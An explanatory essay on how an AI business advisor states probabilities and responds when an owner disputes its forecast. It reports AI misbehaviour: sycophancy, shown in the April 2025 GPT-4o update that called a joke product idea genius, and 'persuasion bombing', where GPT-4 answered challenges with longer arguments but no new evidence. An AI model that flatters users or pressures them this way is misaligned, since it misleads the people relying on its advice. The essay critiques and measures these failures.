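OpenAI's default of not stating confidence as a percentage makes sense for most conversations. Somebody who asks about the population of Paraguay needs "about seven million", and adding "93% confident" would be clutter. Percentages can also look more exact than they are, so they make bad guesses look like measurements when a model is as overconfident as the one that attempted the mathematical conjectures.

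But everyday words have the same problem and make it harder to detect. An overconfident model that writes "likely" misleads the owner as much as one that writes "70%". If the plan fails, the owner can't tell whether the forecast was poor, because the advisor never gave a specific probability.

Words also hide the point at which a decision changes. The new-owner plan, which stands to earn $600,000 or lose $150,000, breaks even at a 20% chance of success. Suppose the advisor calls success "unlikely":

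| How the owner reads "unlikely" | Expected result of the plan |
|---|---|
| 10% | Loses $75,000 |
| 20% | Breaks even |
| 30% | Gains $75,000 |

All three readings are reasonable, and they lead to different decisions. "Roughly one in four" puts the plan slightly above the break-even point, where a cheap trial makes sense. The owner can also multiply the chances of a plan's conditions if they are given as numbers, but not if they are given in words.

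Studies of advice suggest that people don't mind numbers. However, *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* found that speakers tended to use words for their own uncertainty and numbers for the spread of possible outcomes. The difference shrank a great deal when the words and numbers were equally precise, so much of the appeal of words may be their vagueness, which suits an advisor who doesn't want to be held to a forecast.

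Words may work better than a numerical range if the aim is only to remind people that something is uncertain. *Paper summary*, a LessWrong post about five surveys on how people react to uncertain figures, reports that people saw a figure as more uncertain when it came with a verbal reminder than when it came with a numerical range. An advisor can give the owner both a number and a verbal warning, as in "Roughly one in four, and that's a rough estimate."

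*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* sensibly proposes using numbers for forecasts and well-reasoned arguments for advice. An advisor making a forecast might say, "The plan has about a 25% chance of reaching 1,100 customers." If it advises the owner to "try it on 20 practices before hiring anyone," it should explain why, and adding "80% confident" to that explanation would give the owner no further information.

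For strategic questions, the case for giving a few round percentages is stronger than OpenAI's default allows. The advisor should give a percentage when the owner's choice depends on it, explain where it came from, and express other uncertainties in words. The owner can also ask for percentages, which the model should provide under the Spec.

### Flattery about business ideas

Suppose the owner responds to the good reply with, "You're being too negative. I know this market, and we'll get to 2,000." That message contains no evidence about whether the target is realistic. An advisor that now calls the target achievable is being sycophantic, which means changing or softening a judgement to please the asker.

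The best-known case is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it was flattering people. In one of the many examples users had posted, a Reddit user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a novelty gift, and ChatGPT called the idea genius and encouraged a $30,000 investment.

OpenAI said that it had begun rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings from users, and that this weakened the part of training that had limited flattery. The company released the update even though some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. Its other tests looked good, and none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

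User ratings are an especially poor way to detect flattery in strategic advice, because an owner can press thumbs-up within seconds of being praised for a plan that may not fail for two years. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that people who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right, rated its replies as better, and trusted it more. Across 11 models, the AI endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than other people did.

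The Spec now tells models to keep the facts in a reply the same however the user phrases the question. It asks them to be a "firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise. Users can override this rule only with an explicit instruction, so an owner's enthusiasm shouldn't be enough to override it.

OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time on the company's own test designed to provoke them, down from 14.5% for the earlier model.

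Independent tests from the same year found much higher rates when users argued back. In SycEval, Fanous and colleagues challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the models changed their answers in 58% of cases. About three quarters of those changes corrected a wrong answer, so the overall rate can make a model look worse than it is. The harmful changes, from a right answer to a wrong one, occurred in about 15% of cases. All these models are now old, and none of the questions were about business.

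### Models that argue harder

The opposite fault is to defend a bad answer more forcefully when somebody questions it. Steven Randazzo and colleagues reported this in a 2025 study of about 70 Boston Consulting Group consultants who checked GPT-4's work on a business problem. When the consultants tested its facts, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed, GPT-4 often responded with more persuasion, for example by apologizing and then giving new figures and a longer argument for the same recommendation. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

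This is worrying because asking a model to justify its answer is the most natural way to check it. The owner asks why the price cut will work and gets five paragraphs instead of one. Extra paragraphs without new evidence should make no difference, but in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident. Many owners also lack the consultants' training in questioning business arguments.

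GPT-4 is several generations old, so the study can't show how often today's models do this. A model can also be right to defend its answer. If the owner questions the arithmetic behind the 60% and the arithmetic is correct, the advisor should explain it again. The problem arises when the advisor argues more as the owner's doubts grow but has no new evidence.

In both flattery and overpersuasion, the advisor reacts to the owner's attitude when it should react to what the owner knows. Telling a model to "stand firm" could cure flattery but make overpersuasion worse.

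### New facts and reasons, not insistence

The advisor should change its answer when it gets a new fact or a better reason, and not because the owner insists. Probability gives a way to tell how much a message should count:

new odds = old odds × (chance of getting this message if the plan will work ÷ chance of getting it if the plan won't work)

Suppose the advisor gives the new-owner plan a 24% chance, and the owner replies, "I'm certain it'll work." Most owners with a plan feel this way. If 90% of owners whose plans will work would write that message, and 85% of owners whose plans won't, the chance rises from 24% to 25%. Suppose instead the owner replies that four brokers have already agreed in writing to make introductions. If that happens with 60% of the plans that will work and 20% of those that won't, the chance rises to 49%. These figures are invented, but under most reasonable figures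 the second message would still raise the chance much more than the first.

| The owner writes | What the advisor should do |
|---|---|
| "You're too negative. I believe in this." | Keep the answer and ask what the owner has seen |
| "We actually win 30% of the practices that leave rivals, not 10%." | Recalculate, which gives about 1,250 customers in three years |
| "You forgot that customers leave us too." | Check the calculation and correct it if the owner is right |
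| "My last consultant said 2,000 was easy." | Ask for the consultant's reasons, and judge those |
| "Just tell me yes or no." | Give a shorter answer with the same content |

An advisor should ask what the owner has seen, because people often insist when they know something they haven't mentioned. An owner who has sold to dentists for fifteen years may have noticed a rival's customers complaining, but may express this only as a strong feeling. An advisor that dismisses all insistence won't learn about the complaints.

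After the owner's complaint about negativity, the advisor could reply:

> I still think you can't reach 2,000 by selling alone, because you'd need to win about 60% of the practices that leave rivals. I'd change my mind if your win rate were several times higher than 10%, or if a large rival were about to drop out. Have you seen signs of either? If you want to go for 2,000 anyway, that's your decision, and I'll help you plan it so you can stop early if sign-ups are slow.

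This gives the reason once, without adding arguments to win the point, and tells the owner what kind of evidence would matter. It also leaves the choice with the owner, in line with both guides. The Spec tells the model to point out briefly when a request may work against the user's long-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. Anthropic's constitution similarly says that if a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way the model disagrees with, the model can object but should then try to fix it the programmer's way.

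The owner can test an advisor for both faults. In one test, the owner describes the plan in two new chats, adding "I love this idea" to the first and "I have doubts about this idea" to the second, and asks each for the chance of success. Answers of 60% and 15% would mean that the advisor's estimate mostly reflects the owner's attitude. In another, the owner replies "I don't think that's right" without giving a reason. A good advisor asks why or briefly repeats its grounds. If it reverses itself, it had little basis for its first answer. If it sends back a page of new arguments, the owner should look for at least one checkable fact in them.
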